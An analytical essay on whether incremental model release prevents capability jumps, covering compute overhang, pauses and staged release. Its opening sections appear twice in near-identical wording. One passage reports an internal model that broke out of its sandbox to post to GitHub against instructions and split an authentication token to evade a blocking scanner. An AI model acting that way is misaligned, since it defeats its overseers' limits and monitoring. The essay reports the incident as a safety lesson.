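# Whether incremental model release can prevent jumps from algorithmic advances

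## What step-by-step release of AI models is meant to prevent

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI models in a series, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that developers and society can learn from each model before the next arrives. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, traces the practice to its hesitation over publishing its early text generator GPT-2, and has since made it a central part of its safety strategy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called it one of "the most important things we've figured out" in *Our principles*.

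OpenAI hopes that people will encounter advanced AI in many small steps. Critics doubt that a release schedule can ensure this. A laboratory may discover a better training method and end up with a far stronger model than it expected, or a rival may copy a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. Either could happen however gradually companies release their models. Who is right depends a good deal on what counts as a jump and at what stage of a model's life it happens.

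### From training run to public release

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of a vast amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers use a lot of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

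Developers can get a stronger model by using more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running it) or by finding a method that gets more capability out of the same compute, which is called an algorithmic advance. Nobody can predict exactly what a large training run will produce. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that such runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results".

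OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, where staff confine it to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment); internal deployment, where employees use it under close monitoring; and external deployment. A company can later withdraw a model it offers through a website or a paid programming interface, because it keeps the weights, but it cannot recall the weights of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. Months can pass between stages. OpenAI announced around May 2026 that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and in late July the company still allowed only limited internal access to that model.

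A jump is a gain in capability well above what the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. It can occur in the laboratory, in what the public can use, or in what a rival has, and a jump in one need not be a jump in the others. If a developer makes five modest improvements over two years and releases only the last, its customers get a jump even though there was none in the laboratory. If it instead releases a model every month but finds a single very large improvement between two releases, the jump occurs in the laboratory, and the monthly schedule does not prevent it.

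### OpenAI's statements of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI gave its reasons for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely in practice. It concluded that it had to keep learning by deploying weaker versions first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which the first serious test of a powerful system is also the last chance to correct it.

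OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people time to see for themselves what the systems do well and badly, legislators time to write rules, the economy time to adapt, and society time to work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI thought planning in a vacuum would be very difficult and preferred a tight loop of release, observation and correction.

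OpenAI qualified its case for step-by-step release. It thought that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. For those stages, it looked to developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

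OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) ties step-by-step release to a view of how AI progresses. The company had once pictured AGI as a discontinuous moment, when systems fit for toy problems would turn into systems that change the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. On the earlier view, the only way to prepare for the jump is to treat current systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially holding back GPT-2, a decision people still argue about. If progress is continuous, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because observers saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depending on which view they held.

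### The argument in premises

Put together, the two statements yield something like this:

1. A sudden gain in capability is more dangerous than the same gain spread over a longer time.
2. Progress is continuous enough for each model to teach developers and society something useful about the next. **(This is the premise that algorithmic advances threaten.)**
3. Release turns that continuity into experience, because real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss.
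4. Withholding models stores up a jump, since the public then takes in one step what it could have taken in several.
5. So developers should release successive models as they go, in steps small enough to learn from.

I take the danger of sudden change to be the easiest part to grant.

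## What step-by-step release of AI models is meant to prevent

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of AI models, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI traces the practice to its hesitation over publishing GPT-2, an early text generator, and later made it a central part of its safety strategy. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), ranked it among "the most important things we've figured out".

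OpenAI hopes that people will encounter advanced AI in many small steps. Critics doubt that a release schedule can ensure this. A laboratory may discover a better training method and produce a far stronger model than it expected, or a rival may copy a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. Either could happen even if companies release their models gradually. Who is right depends a good deal on what counts as a jump and at what stage of a model's life it happens.

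### From training run to public release

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers use a large amount of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before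 answering.

Developers can get a stronger model by using more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running it) or through an algorithmic advance, a new method that gets more capability out of the same compute. Nobody can predict exactly what a large training run will produce. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that such runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results".

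OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a trained model: research, where staff confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment; internal deployment, where employees use it under close monitoring; and external deployment. A company that releases a model through a website or a paid programming interface keeps the weights and can withdraw the model later. If it releases an open-weight model, it cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Months can pass between stages. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Two months later, even the company's own staff had only limited access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

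A jump is a gain in capability well above what the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. It can occur in the laboratory, in what the public can use, or in what a rival has, and a jump in one need not coincide with a jump in the others. If a developer makes five modest improvements over two years and releases only the last model, its customers get a jump even though progress in the laboratory was gradual. Monthly releases would avoid that, but they would not prevent a jump in the laboratory if the developer found a single very large improvement between two releases.

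### OpenAI's statements of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI gave its reasons for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely in practice. It concluded that it had to keep learning by deploying weaker versions first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which the first serious test of a powerful system is also the last chance to correct it.

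OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people time to see for themselves what the systems do well and badly, legislators time to write rules, and the economy time to adapt. It also lets society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". Because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, OpenAI thought planning without real-world feedback would be very difficult, and it preferred short cycles of release, observation and correction.

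OpenAI hedged this with caveats that later summaries tend to omit. It thought that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably go fast in its final stages. It looked to coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures, and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

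In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, when systems fit for toy problems would turn into systems that change the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the earlier view, developers could only practise for the jump by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power required, which is how OpenAI explained its initial decision to hold back GPT-2. If progress is continuous, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because observers saw it as either harmful to safety or a chance to learn, depending on which view they held.

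### The argument in premises

Put together, the two statements yield something like this:

1. A sudden gain in capability is more dangerous than the same gain spread over a longer time.
2. Progress is continuous enough for each model to teach developers and society something useful about the next.
3. Release turns that continuity into experience, because real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss.
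4. Withholding models stores up a jump, since the public then takes in one step what it could have taken in several.
5. So developers should release successive models as they go, in steps small enough to learn from.

Algorithmic advances threaten premise 2. The other premises are stronger. Legislatures that need a year to write a rule benefit from having that year. Premise 4 follows almost by arithmetic for public use, and a related argument about a "compute overhang" extends it to idle chips.

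There is good evidence for premise 3, though it supports something narrower than public release. The model that disproved the geometry conjecture could work on its own for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave it a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions called for posting to GitHub, a public site for code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and posted to GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model split the token into fragments and reassembled them at runtime to avoid detection. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed failures like these. The company paused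 access, built new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored access for some staff.

The episode shows the value of watching a model in use. OpenAI also took it as a vindication of iterative deployment, but no customer had the model, and a company can learn this way without releasing anything. The episode also counts slightly against premise 2, because experience with earlier, less persistent models had not prepared OpenAI to test for what this one did.

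When a developer trains its next model the same way as the current one but with more compute, much of what it has learned about how the model fails, how people misuse it and which safeguards work is likely to still apply. A new training method can make those lessons less reliable, either by making the model much more capable or by changing its behavior without much gain in capability. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2025, when reasoning models were new, writing that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms".

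Pachocki's view of where algorithms come from gives premise 2 some support. In *An Alien Mind* he treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and observes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If so, better methods should arrive roughly in step with bigger computers, and progress should look fairly smooth over several years. But safety lessons from one model have to still apply to the next, which may come a few months later, and progress that is smooth over the years Pachocki has in mind can still jump within those months.

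OpenAI's own measurements show some of the jaggedness. In November 2026 the company published its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the curve as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with a "huge leap" from there to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. If so, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. This reading is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into units during the period, the sample of test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. If the reading is roughly right, overall progress continued while its source changed twice, and one would expect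 lessons from earlier models to apply less well after such a change. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, a problem that would remain even if the scores improved at a perfectly regular rate.

OpenAI claims that gradual release prevents jumps in what the public encounters, but it assumes that progress in the laboratory will be steady. In 2023 it presented deployment as a means to a gradual transition. Its 2025 statement describes the steady growth in models' usefulness as "an advantage for safety", which treats that steadiness as a fortunate fact that deployment exploits. Because release happens after a model exists, it cannot directly shrink the gain between one training run and the next.

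A developer surprised by its own model can still choose how much of the advance to release. OpenAI listed several options for models whose risks become unacceptable: test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools and technologies developed by the AI but not the AI itself. These measures break a jump in the laboratory into smaller steps before it reaches the public. But they also require withholding the model, at least for a time, despite the warning against this in premise 4.

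### Continuous and gradual

The word "continuous" has also caused confusion. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a reply to the 2025 statement, appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Pieces in the series speak for their authors, not the institute. The reply points out that forecasters call progress continuous when a new observation falls on the trend projected from past data, so continuous progress can still be fast.

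Progress can be continuous without being gradual. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Even if every point falls exactly on that curve, the growth would not seem gradual to people living through it. Conversely, a field that makes no progress for ten years and then improves by 10% overnight has had a discontinuity, though possibly an unimportant one.

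The reply uses this distinction to object to OpenAI's position on either reading. If the company means that progress will stay on trend, it has given no reason for comfort, since an overwhelming change can be predictable and still be unsafe. If it means that progress will be slow, it contradicts its own forecast, in the same statement, that the transformation will start within a few years and that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. The reply accepts this forecast as reasonable but argues that it depends on new processes, such as AI improving itself, and not on extending existing trends.

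This is mostly right, but the reply overreaches when it describes OpenAI as predicting centuries of change compressed into a few years. OpenAI said that the transformation would begin within a few years but did not say how long it would take, so its prediction allows for a slower process than the reply describes. Still, a company that bases its safety strategy on the pace of change might have been expected to say what pace it expected.

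OpenAI's best available answer is that learning from one model to the next requires the two to be similar, which depends on the size of each step. People may learn more from ten small steps in a year than from one large one, even though the world ends up in the same place. Altman's remarks about the economy also suggest that the effects of AI can arrive gradually even when its capability advances quickly. In an August 2026 interview, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻”，经济惯性让技术适应慢于预期* (2026), he recalled expecting GPT-4 to upend the software industry at once in 2023. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. Altman considers this inertia good because it makes the transition smoother and slower.

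Both points have some merit, but small steps help only if there is time between them to find out what went wrong and fix it. Altman himself wrote in April 2026 that the mutual adjustment of society and technology "requires time". Inertia slows the adoption of AI by ordinary firms, but it does not slow a criminal who wants a better hacking tool or a model that has escaped a sandbox, so it offers little protection against the dangers that most worry people about jumps.

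### How the doctrine changed in 2026

OpenAI restated its case for iterative deployment several times in 2026, but expected less of the approach whenever it discussed the most capable models. In *Our principles*, Altman described iterative deployment as a long-held strategy for letting society contend with each new level of capability. He added that it was not the company's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when developers would have to solve serious problems together before proceeding. In November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several organisations, he defended the approach again at the DealBook conference. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of the event, says he described the break-ins as lessons and contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe.

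By then his colleagues were calling for restraint earlier, during training. In September Pachocki wrote that the systems of the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He seems to have meant gains as large as those since 2023, which could still be on trend, so the remark does not quite abandon the view that progress is continuous. But he thought no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which puts a checkpoint well before release. Pachocki has since warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, according to Kanchwala's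 *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a breach. Unlike a release schedule, a capability limit could still bind a laboratory that has released nothing. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, but Mowshowitz objects that perplexity measures only pretraining and misses "at least half the picture". An advance in reinforcement learning could make a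 model far more capable while barely changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own curve as showing that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from such advances.

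## Stored-up progress, the jump that release timing can reduce

The improvement users notice in a new model combines stored-up progress and new discovery. More frequent releases reduce only the stored-up part. Simple arithmetic shows how much each contributes.

### The rise on release day

Suppose a laboratory's best model improves steadily by *g* points a year on some index of capability, and the laboratory releases its best model every *T* years. Steady progress between two releases comes to *gT*. If researchers also discover a new method in that interval, worth a one-off step of *S* points, the next release raises what the public can use by

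*gT* + *S*

Take *g* = 15 and *S* = 6, figures that serve only as an illustration.

| Time between releases | Steady progress (*gT*) | One-off step (*S*) | Rise the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Six months | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Two months | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| One month | 1.25 | 6 | 7.25 |

Releasing a model every two months instead of every year reduces the rise by 12.5 points, all of it from steady progress. The discovery accounts for under a third of the rise with yearly releases and about 70% with two-monthly releases. Even with daily releases, the rise at the release that includes the discovery would be at least six points.

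Frequent releases keep separate discoveries from reaching users all at once. If the laboratory finds three such methods in a year, four months apart, a yearly release delivers 15 + 18 = 33 points at once, while releases every two months deliver at most 8.5 points each. How well frequent releases prevent jumps therefore depends on whether algorithmic progress consists of many small steps or a few large ones. Small improvements that arrive every few weeks are in practice part of *g*, and frequent releases work well for them.

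Developers also delay the release of a finished model to test it. If this delay, *d*, is the same for every model, each release still brings a rise of *gT* + *S*. The public gets each model later and stays *g* × *d* points behind the laboratory. With a delay of four months, the gap is five points, or eleven if the discovery happened within those four months.

Changing the delay does alter the rise. If the developer held the previous model for *d*₁ and holds the new one for *d*₂, the steady part of the rise is *g*(*T* + *d*₁ − *d*₂). Suppose a company that releases every two months cuts its delay from six months to two. Its next release then includes six months of steady progress, or 7.5 points, instead of the usual 2.5. The same thing happens when a company holds one model back for extra safety testing and then returns to its normal schedule.

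### Splitting a step

A developer can release *S* itself in parts. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2 in 2019. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, and looked for problems between releases. In the example above, a laboratory could hold back part of its six-point discovery and include two points of it in each of the next three releases. The public would then see three rises of 4.5 points instead of one of 8.5 and two of 2.5, with the same total of 13.5.

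A company that serves its model over the internet can also withhold fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) until it knows more, or start with trusted users, which is one of the options OpenAI listed for risky models. Unlike releasing a weaker model, restricting access gives trusted users the full jump in capability at once and everyone else the same jump later. This helps against misuse because staff can watch a small group closely, but it does less for legislators and ordinary users, who have no model to learn from in the meantime.

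The laboratory has all six points from the first day, however it divides the release, and its researchers can use the full improvement to build the next model. A rival that finds the same method may also release the improvement all at once, so the public would still see the full jump. Staged release therefore works best when the developer has a clear lead and notices the jump in time to divide it.

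*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting and policy group, would make companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor. Unlike a release schedule, this rule would slow the rate at which one discovery leads to the next, but auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research.

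### Idle chips

Progress can also build up as computing power that nobody is yet using to train AI. People usually call this a compute overhang, though they disagree about what the term means. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that the most common definition among the author's friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this definition as useless because how much hardware is enough depends on how good the methods are. It proposes instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

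An overhang in this sense makes the jump from an algorithmic advance larger. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A laboratory with 1,000 chips might train its models on only 100 of them. If its researchers find a method that gets five times as much out of each chip, its effective compute rises fivefold on the same 100 chips, or fiftyfold if it also uses the other 900. A laboratory that was already using all 1,000 chips would gain only fivefold.

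In the release model, suppose the index rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows by the same factor, and that the fivefold gain adds the six points. A fiftyfold gain then adds about 14.6. The better method is the same in both cases, and the extra 8.6 points come from chips that had been idle.

### The argument for moving sooner

Altman used the idea of overhang in 2023 to explain why OpenAI was in a hurry. He distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how quickly much more powerful systems follow it, a process known as takeoff. He thought the safest combination was an early arrival with a slow takeoff, because developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon and because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

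The journalist Garrison Lovely explains the second reason in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024). Lovely supposes that the first human-level system takes nearly all the computing power anyone can obtain. If making it more capable takes even more, its developer has to wait for new chips, and takeoff can go no faster than the chip supply grows. If the same system arrives ten years later, when chips are cheap and plentiful, its developer can scale it up at once.

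Sympathetic outsiders have added to this argument. They agree that a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be even better, but doubt that it is possible, because chips accumulate and more companies and countries join the race. They also think a month with very capable models is more useful than a month before they exist, because safety researchers can experiment on the systems they actually worry about and governments tend to act once they can see what they are regulating. On this view, it can make sense to give up some time now to gain more later, and a leading laboratory might even do well to use up any existing overhang.

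Iterative deployment does not by itself remove an overhang of idle chips, because training uses those chips and release does not. A developer that released a new model every month, each trained on a tenth of its chips, would still have the overhang. If it instead trained on every chip it owned and released nothing, it would have no idle chips but would build up progress that the public had not seen. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) makes a related distinction between deployment and training, since a laboratory that stops deploying but keeps training can still learn how to build more powerful models.

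Defenders of incremental release can answer that release pays for training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They would rather fund tenfold increases and check the returns after each, which requires a product on the market. Investment in AI surged after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This reply is fair, and it means release does help close the gap between what companies spend on compute and what they could spend.

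However, it closes the gap by raising *g*. If frequent releases bring in enough money to lift steady progress from 15 points a year to 20, the rise every two months in the example goes from 8.5 points to 9.3. Each step is only slightly larger, but society has less time to deal with the same total progress.

Altman's argument is also puzzling because companies in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending on training, so an AGI built soon afterwards would have arrived with a large overhang. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests that the overhang that matters may instead be how much more intelligence the first AGI could get out of the compute that built it, once AI-aided research has improved the methods. An early AGI would have less compute on which to make such improvements. This reading avoids the problem, but it puts the danger in better algorithms, which the timing of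 releases does not control.

Other critics object that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Some defenders accept this and argue from uncertainty. They imagine two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and humanity's chance of survival is 1% if they hold back and zero if they hurry. In the second, overhangs largely determine the speed, and the chance is 5% if they hold back and 50% if they hurry. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% if companies hurry and 3% if they hold back. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed rise from 5% to 50%, which is what the critics doubt.

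### More chips, larger gains

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. Lovely thought the sum fanciful, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Someone who feared a large stock of chips when AGI arrives would not normally try to increase chip production.

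A larger stock of chips may also bring the next algorithmic advance sooner, since researchers find better methods by running experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a model on this premise, measuring capability by the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, because less compute means both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. The premise is contestable, as the paper acknowledges, and it rules out by assumption a takeoff driven by better software alone.

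A defender of Altman could reply that an overhang consists of unused chips, and that companies put new chips to work as soon as they get them. Once companies are spending as much as they can, compute grows only as fast as factories can make chips, so it can't increase suddenly. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* partly supports this reply. If investment would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway, raising it earlier does not change the maximum speed of takeoff. But if takeoff begins before investment reaches the ceiling, extra investment makes takeoff significantly faster. This second case is more likely if AGI arrives soon, as Altman hoped it would.

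Developers can also reassign chips that are in constant use. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and that a copy could run on about eight. By those figures, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies the day training ended. If the model were a capable researcher, every chip used to answer customers' questions would also become part of the overhang.

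### Whether a pause builds overhang

The same reasoning became a standard objection to pausing AI development. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's overview of a 2023 debate about a pause, gives it as a reason why a six-month pause could leave the world worse off than no pause, because hardware would keep improving during the pause and developers would resume with more of it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause of this kind. In the model, the takeoff from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

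Suppose the laboratory pauses for twelve months at the very start. It resumes with four times the compute and twice the research capacity. In Gan's equations, the finishing month *t* satisfies

2^(*t*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 1 ≈ 3.83

where the added 1 is the research capacity that the laboratory gave up while it waited. This gives *t* ≈ 23.2. A pause of a year delays the end by about five months, and the laboratory covers in 11 months what would have taken 18. Progress after the pause is much faster, though it does not catch up completely.

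Gan nonetheless finds that this pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. An extra year with a weak model is fairly safe, and the laboratory then spends less time at the more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk instead. The result assumes that the danger of advancing from one level to the next depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. People who worry about overhang generally think speed is dangerous in itself because it leaves no time to learn from each model, and Gan accepts that a rapid catch-up could add risk if they are right.

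The most forceful recent version of the objection is *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), by the research group Forethought. It criticises Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while continuing to build chips. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion of AI-driven research about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, such an explosion would therefore go 25 times faster than in 2030, so one that might have lasted a year would take two weeks.

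Plan A would store up algorithms as well. Companies could keep inventing methods and would have to publish them, but an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could apply all the banned methods at once. According to Forethought, this makes the pause less stable, because each side has to fear that the other will break the agreement first.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates that fear with numbers. A country six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both pause for two years while compute keeps growing, a secret effort would then cover the same distance in only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have less than half as long to find it.

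### Evidence from other technologies

If pauses usually led to rapid catch-up, we should see it in other technologies. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a clear trend while the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then quickly returned to the trend.

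Only the land speed record came close. The Second World War halted attempts on it, but engineers kept developing engines and produced the jet. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed. The record still did not quite return to its pre-war trend, and progress soon stalled again. Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but technical difficulties caused the pause in their progress, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

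A commenter on Heninger's LessWrong post proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The treaties limited warships but not aircraft, and after 1941 the United States expanded its carrier fleet roughly eightfold. Heninger looked into it and found the available tonnage data unreliable, in places off by a factor of ten. Countries at war also build warships quickly with or without an earlier treaty.

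Heninger suggests several reasons for the missing examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely and often replace it with lasting rules. Investors and talented people leave a field that may stay closed. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, giving manufacturers less reason to improve them, whereas demand for jet engines never depended on racing cars.

Some of this applies less well to AI than it did in 2023. Heninger was describing young industries that depend on promises because they do not yet make money, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised a more basic difference: progress in most technologies is limited by the need for research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper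 during a pause.

How much cheaper computing power becomes during a pause depends on the pause's length. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that the recent shortage of AI hardware is strong evidence that a pause would not remove every bottleneck to superintelligence. A commenter replied that three new generations of chips could appear during a three-year pause. If each were four times better than the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. The fourfold figure comes from comparing two consumer graphics cards, so it is probably too high, but even a much smaller improvement would leave a considerable overhang.

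Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and laboratories can then catch up with where they would have been. He thinks they would partly catch up, but does not claim to know how far. A very large training run goes better if the laboratory did a somewhat smaller one the year before, and researchers discover some algorithmic improvements only by working at large scale. A laboratory that had paused would have neither the earlier run nor those improvements. It would therefore be unlikely to catch up completely, but it could still catch up enough to be dangerous, especially under a plan such as Plan A that keeps adding chips for years.

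### Slowing down without storing up

A government can slow AI development without leaving chips idle. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Such a rule can still create an overhang. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed devotes half its compute to capability research, so lifting the rule overnight would increase the compute for that research tenfold. Raising the 5% share gradually would avoid most of the jump.

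Forethought leans towards limiting hardware and letting software improve slowly. Less stored-up progress would then be available to cause a jump if an agreement failed. Governments could also add chips later, whereas persuading anyone to destroy valuable data centres would be very hard. The approach has substantial drawbacks, since better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Gaining capability from more compute is also probably safer than gaining it from new methods, which may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read.

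Opinion among the companies has moved in this direction. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow how quickly they make models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, who in 2023 had thought it safer for AGI to come early, responded favourably, according to Karpf.

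The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Altman originally argued that moving fast would leave more time later, when models were capable enough to learn from, and by Amodei's account models have reached that point. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

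## Whether algorithmic progress comes in small or large steps

Since 2012, language model researchers have made one or two very large algorithmic improvements and many smaller ones, most of which cut the compute needed for a given result by less than half. The largest improvement helped big models more than small ones, so its benefit kept increasing for years after its discovery as models grew. This makes past progress look more gradual than the inventions that produced it.

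### Measuring an algorithmic gain

Researchers express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to bring the same benefit with the old method. For example, if a developer needs 8 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to reach a certain score with the old method and 2 × 10²¹ with the new one, the gain is four. If the developer uses the new method with the original 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, it gets a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10²² FLOP with the old method, provided the gain is the same at both sizes.

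The gain from a new method often varies with the amount of compute used, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches its performance with *C*/*f*(*C*), and *f*(*C*) might be 6 for a small model and 300 for a large one. A method is scale-invariant if *f* is constant and scale-dependent if *f* changes with *C*.

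Earlier estimates assumed a constant rate of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to historical systems and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. The rate looks steady because the model assumed that software improves exponentially with time, so the result can't settle whether the underlying steps were large or small.

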